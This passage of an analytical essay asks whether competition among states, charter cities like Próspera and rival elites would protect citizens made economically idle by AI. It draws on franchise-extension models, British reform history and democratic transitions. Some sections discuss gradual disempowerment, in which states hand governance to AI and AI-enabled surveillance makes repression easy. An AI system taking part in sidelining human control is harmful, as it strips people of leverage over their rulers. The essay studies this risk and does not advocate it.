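In the United States, Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025 a lobbying group linked to the Honduran zone Próspera was pressing for legislation that would free such cities from many federal rules. Empty land is easy to govern differently, but an earlier American plan shows that it can be hard to attract residents there. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* reports that lawmakers in six states considered "Prosperity Zones"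 with tax breaks and other incentives. Local officials saw the zones as competitors to their own authority, and nobody wanted to move to the unpopulated areas planners had in mind.

### Próspera

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, has come closer than any of the other projects to being a working rival government. *Honduras Próspera*, on founder Erick Brimen's website, dates Próspera's approval to December 2017. The project began with 4.7 acres and has grown to about 1,000, including land on the mainland. Landowners join voluntarily, and their land must be almost uninhabited. Honduran criminal law still applies there, but Próspera has its own taxes, commercial law and arbitration center, where several retired American judges hear cases.

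According to Próspera, residents vote "with their feet" when they sign its Agreement of Coexistence, a contract that everyone who joins must accept. Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* praises this arrangement because Próspera cannot change the terms without exposing itself to lawsuits, whereas most governments have legal immunity. This protects residents, but how much depends on what they could collect. Próspera ZEDE's *Resolution Approving Updated Agreements of Coexistence* (2021) includes a version for e-residents, who can do business in the zone without living there. That version caps Próspera's liability at its insurance cover or 15% of the previous year's tax revenue minus other known claims, whichever is larger.

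Residents can leave Próspera much more easily than they can influence how it is run. During the early years, landowners elect two of the nine council members, with one vote for each square meter they own. Residents may elect two more, with one vote each, but the members listed on Próspera's official site represent only the company, the property owners and the zone's technical secretary. Residents will be able to repeal any rule by direct vote once there are 10,000 of them. In March 2026 Próspera had 255 physical residents, up from 79 in August 2024, and 2,144 people or companies with some form of electronic residency.

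Próspera's main trouble has been with Honduras. In 2022 a new Congress repealed the law behind the zones and voted to remove them from the constitution. Próspera says the constitutional change never took effect because the next session did not ratify it. The company brought a claim against Honduras for $10.775 billion. Its general counsel told Inside Climate News that the country could avoid paying by honoring its promise of 50 years of legal stability (*In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*). In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional.

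Próspera says that investment treaties and the rights it had already acquired allow it to keep operating, but it also warns in a legal notice that anyone who relies on the zone's continued existence does so at their own risk.

The claim is going ahead. Honduras left ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, in 2024, but IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that President Nasry Asfura signed its convention again on March 6, 2026. Two weeks later, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to rule on Honduras's objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case.

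Próspera was still doing business that July, when it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (La Prensa, *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, 2026). Its relations with the Honduran state then got worse. In September the attorney general's office prepared legal action because Próspera had appointed its own civil prosecutor (Lopez, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*, 2026). Próspera asked for talks after the office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The same week, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the special zones as legally void.

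Próspera does put pressure on the Honduran government, but this has little to do with competition for residents. Its 255 inhabitants are negligible next to Honduras's population of about ten million. The pressure comes from investors with treaty rights and a very large claim, and ordinary Hondurans who are unhappy with their government have neither.

### Whom these places would take

Almost anyone can apply to live in Próspera, subject to a criminal background check. According to NS Nodes, an online guide to such projects, citizens of some countries, including China and Venezuela, need an extra review. In 2021 residency cost foreigners $1,300 a year and Hondurans $260. Próspera has since cut the fee to $130, though full-time residents must also have insurance. This is very cheap compared with Mauritius.

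Próspera earns much more from some residents than from others. Its *Lump Sum Tax Program* lets people who are not tax residents anywhere else pay a flat $5,000 a year instead of income tax. They must register a business and visit for at least seven consecutive days within a year of signing up. A full-time resident with no income who spent $10,000 of savings in the zone would pay about $250 in sales tax, plus the $130 fee.

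Próspera would have little reason to turn her away, because she would cost it very little, but it would also have little reason to support her. Employers in the zone must pay into accounts that workers can use for welfare, but someone without a job has no employer to pay in for her. Próspera has also promised to cap total taxes at 7.5% of the zone's output, starting in 2030 or when it passes 50,000 physical residents, whichever is later. If output reached $100,000 per resident, the cap would allow at most $7,500 per resident for all public spending, and Honduras would take 12% of that. Any revenue above the cap would go back to taxpayers, so people who had paid little tax would get little of it.

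Other projects select for usefulness or wealth more directly. Morazán, another Honduran zone, was meant largely for Honduran workers, who could rent homes there near factory jobs. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* identifies Morazán's owner as an Italian businessman who has also invested in Próspera. Srinivasan's Network School, a campus in Malaysia for people interested in network states, has charged members a monthly fee for room and board.

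Srinivasan's plan does give a network state one reason to want members who have no income. The network state would publish its population, income and landholdings to persuade existing states to recognize it, and a member with no income adds as much to the population as a rich one. But an online member counts toward the population and costs nothing, so the network state could benefit from counting her without giving her anywhere to live. Cheap robots might change this by making food and housing so inexpensive that a new city could take in poor residents for a very small fee. The city would then really compete for them, as long as they could pay the fee.

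Countries already compete for people whose work they do not need, if those people bring an income with them. Panama, for example, offers residency and discounts to foreign pensioners with a guaranteed pension of at least $1,000 a month. Idle citizens could also become attractive if they owned shares in AI companies or received a basic income that they could spend abroad. But if their own government paid the income, that government would decide whether they kept it after they left.

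## The view that competition helps only people with something to offer or withhold

Panama competes for foreign pensioners because they bring money. Skeptics think competition always works this way, with rivals courting only people who can give them something or hurt them by withholding something. If citizens could do neither, rulers would still compete with each other, but for computer chips, engineers or territory.

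### Why an elite would share power

The skeptics' theory of democracy comes largely from two economists, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* argues that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Handing out money instead would have cost the elites less in the long run and left them in charge, but the poor know that the money will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes the promise of future help believable. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that rivalry within the elite also played a part, but they think the threat of revolution mattered more.

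Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can revolt in some periods, but in others a revolt would be hopeless. A successful revolution destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rest to the poor. In each period the elite decides whether to extend the vote and, if it does not, how much to give the poor. The amount it can give is limited because very high taxes would drive wealth into uses the state cannot tax.

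Suppose a poor person gets 30 a period with no transfer and 55 with the largest possible one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment next period is worth nine-tenths of the same payment now, so a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period, and getting 30 forever is worth 300. Suppose a revolution would be worth 400 in total, and democracy 450. If the elite offers nothing, the poor will revolt as soon as they can.

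The elite might promise to pay the full 55 whenever the poor are able to revolt. If they can revolt in only one period out of ten, a poor person can expect 55 now and an average of 32.5 in each later period. The later periods are worth 292.5 today, so the whole promise is worth 347.5, which is less than the 400 from revolution. Even 55 now and a guarantee of the vote at the next threat would be worth only about 396, so the elite has to extend the vote immediately.

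If the poor can revolt in eight periods out of ten, later periods average 50 and the promise is worth up to 505. The elite can then prevent a revolution without giving up power, and without paying the maximum, by raising incomes to a little over 42 in each threatening period. This approach works once the poor can revolt in more than one period in three. Oddly, this means the poor are less likely to get the vote when they are well organized. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

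The figure of 450 keeps the example simple. In the original model, democratic voters take the largest transfer in every period. The vote would then be worth 550, and people might accept one payment and wait for the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their formal result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Historians and economists also disagree about whether the theory fits the history. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the British prime minister Earl Grey, whose remarks they use as evidence.

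For citizens whose work is not needed, the important case is the one in which revolt can never succeed. The elite can then leave the poor with 30 a period forever, and it has no reason to offer transfers or the vote. In the model, greater inequality makes revolution more attractive, so people would have a great deal to gain from overthrowing an elite that owned nearly all the AI, but this would not help them if they had no means of doing so.

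The model also treats the poor as a single player who never has trouble organizing. Real rebels have to find one another and agree on a time and place. Surveillance can stop them at that stage, so if it is good enough, a ruler might never have to fight a revolution.

Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, unlike those at the model's starting point. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back. They know that coups happen, but they reason that excluding people becomes hard once political parties have formed. Much of the argument about idle citizens is about whether excluding them would still be hard, since a party whose members cannot strike, fight or withhold taxes would be easier to ban.

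### Which states win

Rivalry between states might still force rulers to behave well if well-run countries replaced badly run ones. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) contrast their view with earlier work by the economist Jeffrey Ely, in which people move voluntarily to places with better institutions and efficient institutions spread, as they might among Tiebout's towns. Levine and Modica doubt that neighbors have usually welcomed newcomers. They think institutions have spread mainly through invasion and conflict, which favor powerful states whether or not life in them is good.

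In one model, officials live on taxes, and producers work less when taxes rise. Officials would rather buy jewelry than swords, but they need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewelry. If taxpayers can appeal to the courts forever, swords raise no revenue and officials buy none. As legal protection weakens, swords become more useful, and the state becomes stronger. With no protection, a few swords may be enough to take everything worth taking. Unless military strength is itself very valuable to the public, the strongest state protects its taxpayers less than would be best for overall welfare.

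Suppose two states share ten regions. While both hold land, each has a one in ten chance per period of taking a region from the other. A state that holds all ten is much safer. The stronger state would then lose its first region once in 10,000 periods on average, and the weaker state once in 1,000. In the very long run, the stronger state holds everything about 90% of the time and the weaker one about 9%. The weaker state might be a much better place to live, but that would not help it survive.

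Levine and Modica find some support in history. By their count, a single state dominated China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, and Egypt for 87% of the 1,617 years after 2686 BCE. India and post-Roman continental Europe are large exceptions, which they attribute to strong outsiders protected by water, mountains or desert. England, for example, was hard to invade and kept supporting the weaker side in continental wars. Where outsiders are strong, no state dominates for long, and efficient institutions survive more often. International rivalry can therefore help decent governments survive, though in this account the reason is geography, not their popularity.

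The model does not include AI. In it, producers can use their labor as leverage, restraining officials by working less. A state that owned robots would not face this restraint, because the robots would not slow down when the state took all their output.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect international rivalry to push people out of government as well as the economy. A country that relied on people for defense, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that handed these tasks to AI. Leaders might hand over the tasks reluctantly, and each step might look sensible. But citizens influence a state by being needed as well as by voting. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may matter more, and that people overlook this because they have never lived in a state that could do without them.

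Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI and shared out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state depended less and less on them. The state would then gain leverage over the people it was supporting. They make a similar point about checks and balances. Voters can use the state to control companies, but companies can also use their wealth to influence the state, and nothing guarantees that the stronger influence will serve people.

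### Do states have to keep up?

This argument holds only if states that fall behind suffer for it. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a reason to think the gaps between states could become very large. Companies usually stop growing because large groups of people are hard to coordinate. Copies of one AGI with the same goals would not have this difficulty. A country that let a single AGI run everything might therefore outcompete countries that refused to.

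In the discussion below Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that war would create this pressure, but asked what countries compete on otherwise, and what makes the inefficient ones disappear. A company that falls too far behind goes bankrupt, but a country with slow growth usually just continues to grow slowly. Its voters may choose a new government, but then governments are competing to please voters, which is what people with the hopeful view want. Dai answered that inefficient countries would survive but lose resources and bargaining power, until they had little say in what happened to the world.

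Shah's objection seems right about peacetime, since North Korea has lasted for decades next to a far richer South Korea. Dai's answer is also less alarming for an idle citizen than it sounds, because people can live well in a country with no influence as long as nobody conquers it. But North Korea also shows the danger of weak competition between states. A government that does not have to be efficient can support people whose work it does not need, but it can also treat them terribly, and the choice is left to whoever holds power at home.

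### Fewer followers

Rulers, even totalitarian ones, have always needed many people to use force for them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this protects the public in two ways. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both protections.

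They would also change what rival factions want from the public. A general who plans a coup today needs officers who will bring their units along, and soldiers who will follow those officers. If a few dozen technicians could control the same amount of force, rival generals would try to win over the technicians instead. The generals might compete as fiercely as ever, and the technicians might become very rich, but everyone else would have nothing to offer either side.

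War has probably given ordinary people some of their best bargaining positions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of why democracies arose and lasted, notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and higher taxes. Democracies have also tended to win their wars and, on some evidence, to grow faster than autocracies, which has given rulers a reason to tolerate democracy even when they disliked it. Von Knebel thinks automation could remove these advantages. Drones don't depend on soldiers who believe in the cause, and AI could help a dictator handle the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

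Von Knebel is less convinced that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. The usual answer is that rulers will make concessions even to rebels who cannot win, if putting down a revolt is difficult enough. But that offers citizens little protection if AI makes repression easy. Von Knebel disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about how much rulers feared rebels and how much they needed soldiers, but rulers of an automated state might neither fear idle citizens as rebels nor need them as soldiers.

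There is already some evidence that AI helps governments control unrest. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes research by Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. China has also exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. These findings suggest that a government can buy some protection from protest without conceding anything. But they concern cameras used by human police in a country that still needs its workers, so they do not show what a government would do with an automated army.

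Elites might also have more to lose from keeping democracy than they did in the industrial age, and less to fear from ending it. A car factory was hard to divide up without damaging it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Income from AI would be much easier to divide, and people without wages would have good reason to demand a large share.

### Fewer rivals

Very few companies may own the advanced AI. Carvalho reports that in 2023 developers in the United States produced 61 notable machine-learning models and developers in China 15, with every other country further behind. If the best systems stay expensive, Carvalho expects governments to support a few leading companies, relax the rules for them and limit the competition they face in the name of national security. These companies could collude fairly easily. They could also become so closely tied to the state that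 business and government would no longer be meaningful rivals.

Other countries would have trouble protecting their citizens. Their income tax revenue would collapse as machines replaced workers, and they would struggle to tax companies based in California or China. Those companies could shift their profits to tax havens, and governments might keep undercutting one another's tax rates. A company that supplied most of a country's artificial labor could also threaten to switch it off, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The power to stop the economy would have passed from workers to foreign suppliers of AI.

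Competition between elite factions might fade for a related reason. One old and rather cynical interpretation of elections is that they let factions take turns in office without fighting. Carvalho worries that AI could give a narrow elite such similar interests that its members no longer needed to take turns. Wealthy families might not even need customers. Carvalho imagines one that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. The family would no longer buy or sell much, so the state would have few transactions to tax.

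This is deliberately a worst case, and parts of it are uncertain. When Carvalho wrote, AI already looked less likely to stay concentrated, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful model that was reportedly cheap to train. By late 2026 the best freely downloadable models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. If advanced AI becomes cheap everywhere, companies will have much less power over governments, and many more countries and factions will be able to compete. Carvalho thinks the main danger would remain, because it comes from people no longer being needed, which might be just as true if many rivals had their own AI as if only a few did.

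But Carvalho still sees some value in competition. The essay recommends stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems for democracies outside the United States. Carvalho expects AI companies to lobby heavily against stronger competition policy, and suggests that citizens may have to rely on "rivalry between elite factions" or on a faction that sympathizes with them. This is close to the hopeful view, except that citizens would need to use the rivalry while it lasted.

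### What could give citizens leverage again

In some recent replies, writers accept the skeptics' premise and look for new forms of leverage, such as ownership of AI (Goldstein and Salib) or weapons. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. Rulers would then have a reason to appease the public again. But this would be a dangerous way to restore people's bargaining power, since terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons. The private groups with AGI that Bullock and colleagues worry about also might not depend on idle citizens any more than the state did.

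Von Knebel also considers a milder outcome, in which elites provide basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf monarchies do. Such regimes might be the most stable autocracies, because they would have some of the popular support that has helped democracies. Their citizens could be quite comfortable, but would have little recourse if a later ruler decided that the services cost too much.

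## Was the vote granted or forced?

Most European elites widened the franchise without first losing a revolution, and economists disagree about why. Lizzeri and Persico think much of the elite stood to gain from it, while Acemoglu and Robinson think the elite gave way out of fear. The answer matters a great deal for people whose work is not needed, because rulers may not fear them either. The best evidence comes from Britain, where researchers can compare how constituencies and individual politicians responded to unrest nearby.

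### Britain's three reforms

In 1830 at most 3% of English people could vote. Manchester had no member of Parliament, while some boroughs with fewer than a dozen voters had two. The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from the emptiest boroughs and gave them to industrial cities and the counties. It also gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and roughly doubled the electorate. A second act, in 1867, gave the vote to many urban workers and increased the electorate by another 88%. A third, in 1884, added many farm laborers, after which about one person in five could vote.

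If elites widened the franchise to get public goods, spending on them should have grown. If they did it to pacify the poor, the poor should have received more money. Lizzeri and Persico's figures fit the first account better. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Poor relief, the welfare system of the time, fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

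Parliament even made welfare less democratic during these years. Some parishes had set poor relief at meetings open to everyone, where crowds of poor people came to vote for more of it. Acts of 1818–19 and 1834 gave the wealthiest property owners, including those who lived elsewhere, up to six votes each on poor relief. People who lived on relief therefore lost influence over it around the time the middle class was gaining the vote.

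The spending figures cannot settle the question, though. Fast-growing cities needed sewers regardless of who could vote, and the new town councils took decades to build them. Working people also gained in ways that don't appear in budgets, such as the legalization of strikes after the 1867 reform. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have contributed to reform. They argue only that the elite could have had enough reason to extend the vote without it.

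### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Machines helped cause a wave of rural riots before the 1832 act. Farm laborers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing (beating grain loose from its husks). A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, laborers across much of southern and eastern England smashed these machines, burned barns and haystacks, and demanded money from farmers. The riots are called the Swing riots because many farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing.

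Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes known to have a machine and 13.6% of the others. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with little clay had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had no more unrest than other parishes in earlier decades. This is fairly convincing evidence that the machines themselves led to riots.

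The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work.

The rioters are a useful comparison for people displaced by AI, but farmers still needed them at harvest. The rioters mostly wanted higher wages and more work, according to Aidt and Leon's *Structural factors or contagion?*, and in many places they settled with local farmers and parish officials. The state was much harsher. It had arrested about 2,000 people by December 1830, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

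### How the riots affected the 1831 election

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck tested whether the riots made existing voters more willing to accept reform. Britain held a general election in the summer of 1830, before most of the riots, and another in the spring of 1831, after they had died down. The second was in effect a referendum on the Reform Bill. Of the two main parliamentary factions, the Whigs supported the bill and the Tories opposed it.

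Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farmland, so its voters would have known about burning barns nearby. Aidt and Franck found that each additional riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results, the local economy and landowners' power to choose candidates. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 points of this rise to the riots. They call that about half the increase, though it is closer to two-fifths.

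The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, as they would if the places with riots had long been more hostile to the Tories. To test whether these places were already turning against the Tories, Aidt and Franck also used the way the unrest spread. It began at Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the roads, as laborers saw or heard what others were doing. Towns many days' walk from Sevenoaks therefore had fewer riots, for reasons that probably had little to do with their politics. When Aidt and Franck used only the differences in rioting that this distance predicts, each riot added about 2.5 points, enough to explain the whole swing to the reformers.

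That larger estimate is less secure, because distance from Sevenoaks is hard to separate from other features of geography and predicts the riots only weakly after controlling for latitude and longitude. The smaller estimate is still substantial. Fear is the most likely explanation, because the rioters had no organized campaign for parliamentary reform that could have persuaded voters instead.

### Why members of Parliament voted for reform

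The government had called the 1831 election because its bill had survived a vote in the House of Commons by only 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examine how 466 English members voted that night. Most followed their faction, but 37 Tories supported the bill and eight Whigs opposed it, more than enough to decide the result.

The Swing riots seem to have made no difference to these members, many of whom spent the winter in London. Violence in towns appeared to matter when Aidt and Franck looked at it alone, but when they compared it directly with peaceful campaigning, only the campaigning had a clear effect. Members were more likely to support the bill if their constituents had sent petitions for it or many people in their county had attended meetings about reform. An extra 10,000 participants in such meetings and demonstrations raised the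 chance of a yes vote by about 2.5 percentage points.

Self-interest also played a part. The bill increased the number of county seats from 80 to 144 and extended the county vote to tenants whom landlords could influence. County members were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. But members whose own seats were due to disappear were not clearly more likely to oppose it.

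Aidt and Franck estimate that if every member had faced a fairly high number of petitions instead of a fairly low one, about ten more would have voted yes. Because the majority was one, almost any influence could have been decisive, and we can't tell from the vote which was indispensable. It is also hard to separate the effect of peaceful protest completely from that of fear. A meeting in Warwickshire in May 1830 drew more than 100,000 people, and a politician might reasonably have wondered what such a crowd would do if Parliament ignored it.

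Fear probably mattered more at the end. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, offered to resign in May 1832 when he could not get it through. Unrest followed in the industrial towns, with some support from middle-class reformers. The King then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tories let it through.

### Who benefited from the unrest

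The farm laborers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832. Whig leaders had wanted to enfranchise "respectable" property owners long before the riots, partly because they expected these owners to support them. The Whigs never sought the laborers' support, before or after the 1832 act. Aidt and Franck suggest that frightened voters saw limited reform as a way to keep radical leaders from joining forces with the poor.

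The 1832 reform fits neither account well. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite shares power with the people who threaten it, but in 1832 it shared power with their better-off neighbors. The reform doesn't support the hopeful view either, since the Whigs looked for allies among people with property and passed over those whose work the machines were replacing. The laborers had influence through disorder, but other people received most of the benefit. Two years later, Parliament gave property owners more control over the relief that many laborers depended on.

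Later protests had mixed results. The Chartists, who demanded the vote for working men, built the greatest mass movement of the century, but their demonstration in April 1848 failed. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." Unrest also came before the acts of 1867 and 1884, but by then reform societies and politicians were organizing much of it. In 1884, Radical and Liberal leaders encouraged protests to pressure their own Whig allies. This is closer to the hopeful view's prediction that one part of the elite will use the public against another. But the new voters were mostly workers whom employers needed.

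### Evidence from other countries

Britain might be unusual, so *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009) uses data on voting rights around the world since representative government began. Extensions of the vote to poorer classes tended to follow revolutionary threats. Extensions to women seem to have followed electoral calculations, because parties already competing for working-class voters wanted to know which party women would support.

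The distinction is helpful, but it is hard to measure how threatened an elite felt. Unrest at home is an imperfect measure, because protests may grow when people expect a reform to pass. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead measured the threat to European elites between 1820 and 1938 by revolutions in neighboring countries. They too found that threats made reform more likely.

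The evidence on soldiers is less clear. Aidt and Jensen found some signs that war triggered reform, but in *Conquered or Granted?* the size of the army never predicts an extension of the vote. That is some evidence against the idea that rulers gave men the vote because they needed them to fight, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because a government might promise soldiers the vote during a war and grant it after most of them have gone home.

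Italy's 1912 reform shows how little a wider franchise may change at first. The electorate roughly trebled, and most of the new voters were peasants and workers. The law also let illiterate men vote at a younger age if they had done military service. The Liberals, who had governed under the narrower franchise, still kept their majority at the next election, in 1913. Catholic voters supported many Liberal candidates under an informal agreement, the Gentiloni pact, in return for promises such as opposing divorce.

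The Italian elite risked little by extending the vote if it could still control who won elections. Citizens who kept the vote after their work was no longer needed might also find that an elite controlled who won, and unlike Italian workers, they would not be able to strike.

### Votes for women

Women gained the vote in most countries without anyone seriously expecting them to overthrow the state. Women's suffrage is therefore the most promising large case for the view that competition can lead rulers to include people they do not fear.

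Teele (2020) finds in *Women & the Vote* that 44% of countries enfranchised women gradually, after at least some men could already vote. Teele argues that reform in these countries usually required a party that faced enough competition to want new voters and believed that women would support it. Women's organizations helped with both conditions by showing politicians what women wanted and offering a network that could bring women to the polls.

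Parties of any kind could support women's suffrage when they expected to gain from it. Quebec's Liberals switched to supporting it in 1939, when they were in danger of losing and hoped that women would help them. In Chile, conservatives expected to benefit because they thought Catholic women would vote for them. In the 32 countries for which Teele could identify the party in power at the time of reform, left, center and right were almost equally common.

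Conservatives who could no longer prevent women's suffrage often insisted on limiting it to the women most likely to support them. Norway gave the vote only to women with property in 1907, and Britain began in 1918 with older and wealthier women.

DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, objects to the word "granting" because in the great majority of countries a women's movement had demanded the vote first. But these movements worked mainly through petitions, marches and bargaining with politicians. Some British campaigners broke windows and set fires, which caused alarm but was never likely to bring down the government.

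Women worked in factories, on farms and at home, and governments badly needed their work during the world wars. But the parties in Teele's account wanted their votes, not their work, which supports the hopeful view.

Idle citizens might find it harder to repeat women's success. Women belonged to every class, so parties of the left and right could each hope to win many of their votes. People without wages would probably agree much more about taxes and transfers, so a party whose supporters would have to pay for those transfers could expect few of their votes. The women's case also depends on elections that already decided who governed. Turkey gave women the vote without a large local movement, but it was a one-party state at the time, so their votes could not remove the government.

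### People with no work to offer

Lawmakers have often treated usefulness as a condition of citizenship. *Conquered or Granted?* quotes an early Costa Rican constitution that limited citizenship to people with a useful profession or a known means of support. Imperial Brazil required voters to have a minimum income. Inflation eventually allowed even servants to qualify, but beggars and vagabonds still did not.

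In Britain, the closest match to economically idle citizens is probably the people who lived on poor relief. Few employers needed them, and they rarely threatened the state. Politicians had competed for votes through three major reforms, yet people on relief could not vote until 1917. By then Britain needed enormous numbers of soldiers and workers for a war, so even their eventual inclusion is not clear evidence that competition helps people whom nobody needs.

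## Do divided elites turn to the public or to each other?

Members of an elite who fall out can look for new supporters or make a deal with each other that changes nothing for everyone else. Political scientists have studied this choice most closely in dictatorships that were starting to break down.

### Softliners, hardliners and pacts

In 1986 the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter published *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, which drew on cases from southern Europe and Latin America. They divided the people who run a dictatorship into hardliners, who want to keep it as it is, and softliners, who think it will eventually need some sort of election to be accepted. According to *Transitions to Democracy*, Quinio's 1987 review of the project's volumes, a transition starts when the rulers begin to guarantee rights such as habeas corpus and free speech, and ends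 when that opening has led to a new regime.

The opposition also splits into moderates who will bargain and radicals who will not. Softliners and moderates may then agree on a pact in which each promises to respect what the other cares about most. For example, the army might escape prosecution and the rich might keep their property, while the opposition gets free elections.

O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that every transition began, directly or indirectly, with a split among the rulers. Schmitter still thought so about 25 years later, in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*. He wrote that crowds usually appeared after a transition had begun, though elites often started one because they feared larger crowds later. He added that autocrats had become better at putting down revolts but could not prevent factions from forming in their own ranks.

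This is encouraging for people with little leverage, since a split among elites can begin without them. But Schmitter also found that the new democracies threatened the rich much less than he had expected. The rich noticed this too, which was one reason they stopped defending dictators.

### Why reformers misjudge the public

The political scientist Adam Przeworski turned this account into a game in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). Reformers inside a dictatorship move first, and can leave things as they are or allow some independent organizations. If they open up, their opponents can accept the new limits or keep organizing for full democracy. If the opponents keep organizing, the reformers must crack down or give way.

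Suppose the reformers value a slightly looser dictatorship at 10, the existing one at 7, a successful crackdown at 5, democracy at 4 and a failed crackdown at 0. If everyone knows that a crackdown has an even chance of success, attempting one is worth 2.5 to the reformers, so they would rather accept democracy. The regime's opponents will therefore keep organizing. Reformers who foresee this won't open up at all, because they would be exchanging the existing dictatorship, worth 7 to them, for democracy, worth 4.

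Reformers may open up if they overrate their own strength. If they believe a crackdown has a nine in ten chance of success, it is worth 4.5 to them, slightly more than democracy, which is worth 4. They will then expect their opponents to accept the limits, an outcome worth 10 to the reformers. But if the opponents think the odds are even, they will carry on. Once the streets are full, the reformers see their error and settle for democracy.

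Hardliners can also mistakenly promote a colleague who secretly prefers democracy. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) studied democratizations since 1800 and found this in 7–12% of cases, depending on how one defines democratization. In Spain, the best-known example, Francisco Franco and his allies trusted Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez to preserve the dictatorship, but the two men dismantled it. In another 8–12% of cases, reformers made concessions and then lost control.

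The public is easy to misjudge because people often protest only when enough others do. *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (Hermansson, 1992) uses a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter to explain the sudden crowds of 1989. In an example with 100 people, one will protest alone, one will join if 1 other person is protesting, one if 2 are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up protesting. If the person who needed 1 companion needs 2 instead, the first protester stays alone. A ruler could hardly tell these two populations apart beforehand.

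### Poland's round table

In 1981 Poland's Communist government crushed Solidarity, a trade union with nearly ten million members. In 1988 price increases set off strikes in mines, steelworks and shipyards, and the government agreed to talk. Treisman reports that the Communists hoped the opposition would support painful economic measures, including further price changes.

The pact of April 1989 seemed to protect Poland's Communists by guaranteeing them and their allies 65% of the seats in the lower house of parliament. Solidarity could compete for the rest and for all 100 seats in a new upper house. In June, it won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 seats in the upper house. One senior Communist said that nobody had predicted such a defeat even in "our darkest nightmares." The guaranteed majority depended on two small parties that had always obeyed the Communists. Both parties changed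 sides, and by September a Solidarity adviser, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, was leading the government.

In Poland, pensioners and people without jobs could vote just as miners could, and their votes helped turn a limited deal into a change of government. But they got that chance because the workers who produced the coal, steel and ships the state needed had gone on strike. Poland is therefore good evidence that a split elite may turn to the public, but it gives little reason to think the elite would do so if it didn't need the public's work.

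The strikers did not gain much economically from their victory. In 1990 the new government freed most prices and cut subsidies, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to more than 10% by the end of 1991. Treisman notes that political reform can substitute for material benefits, and that new democratic leaders often don't redistribute to the groups that protested.

### How often the public made the difference

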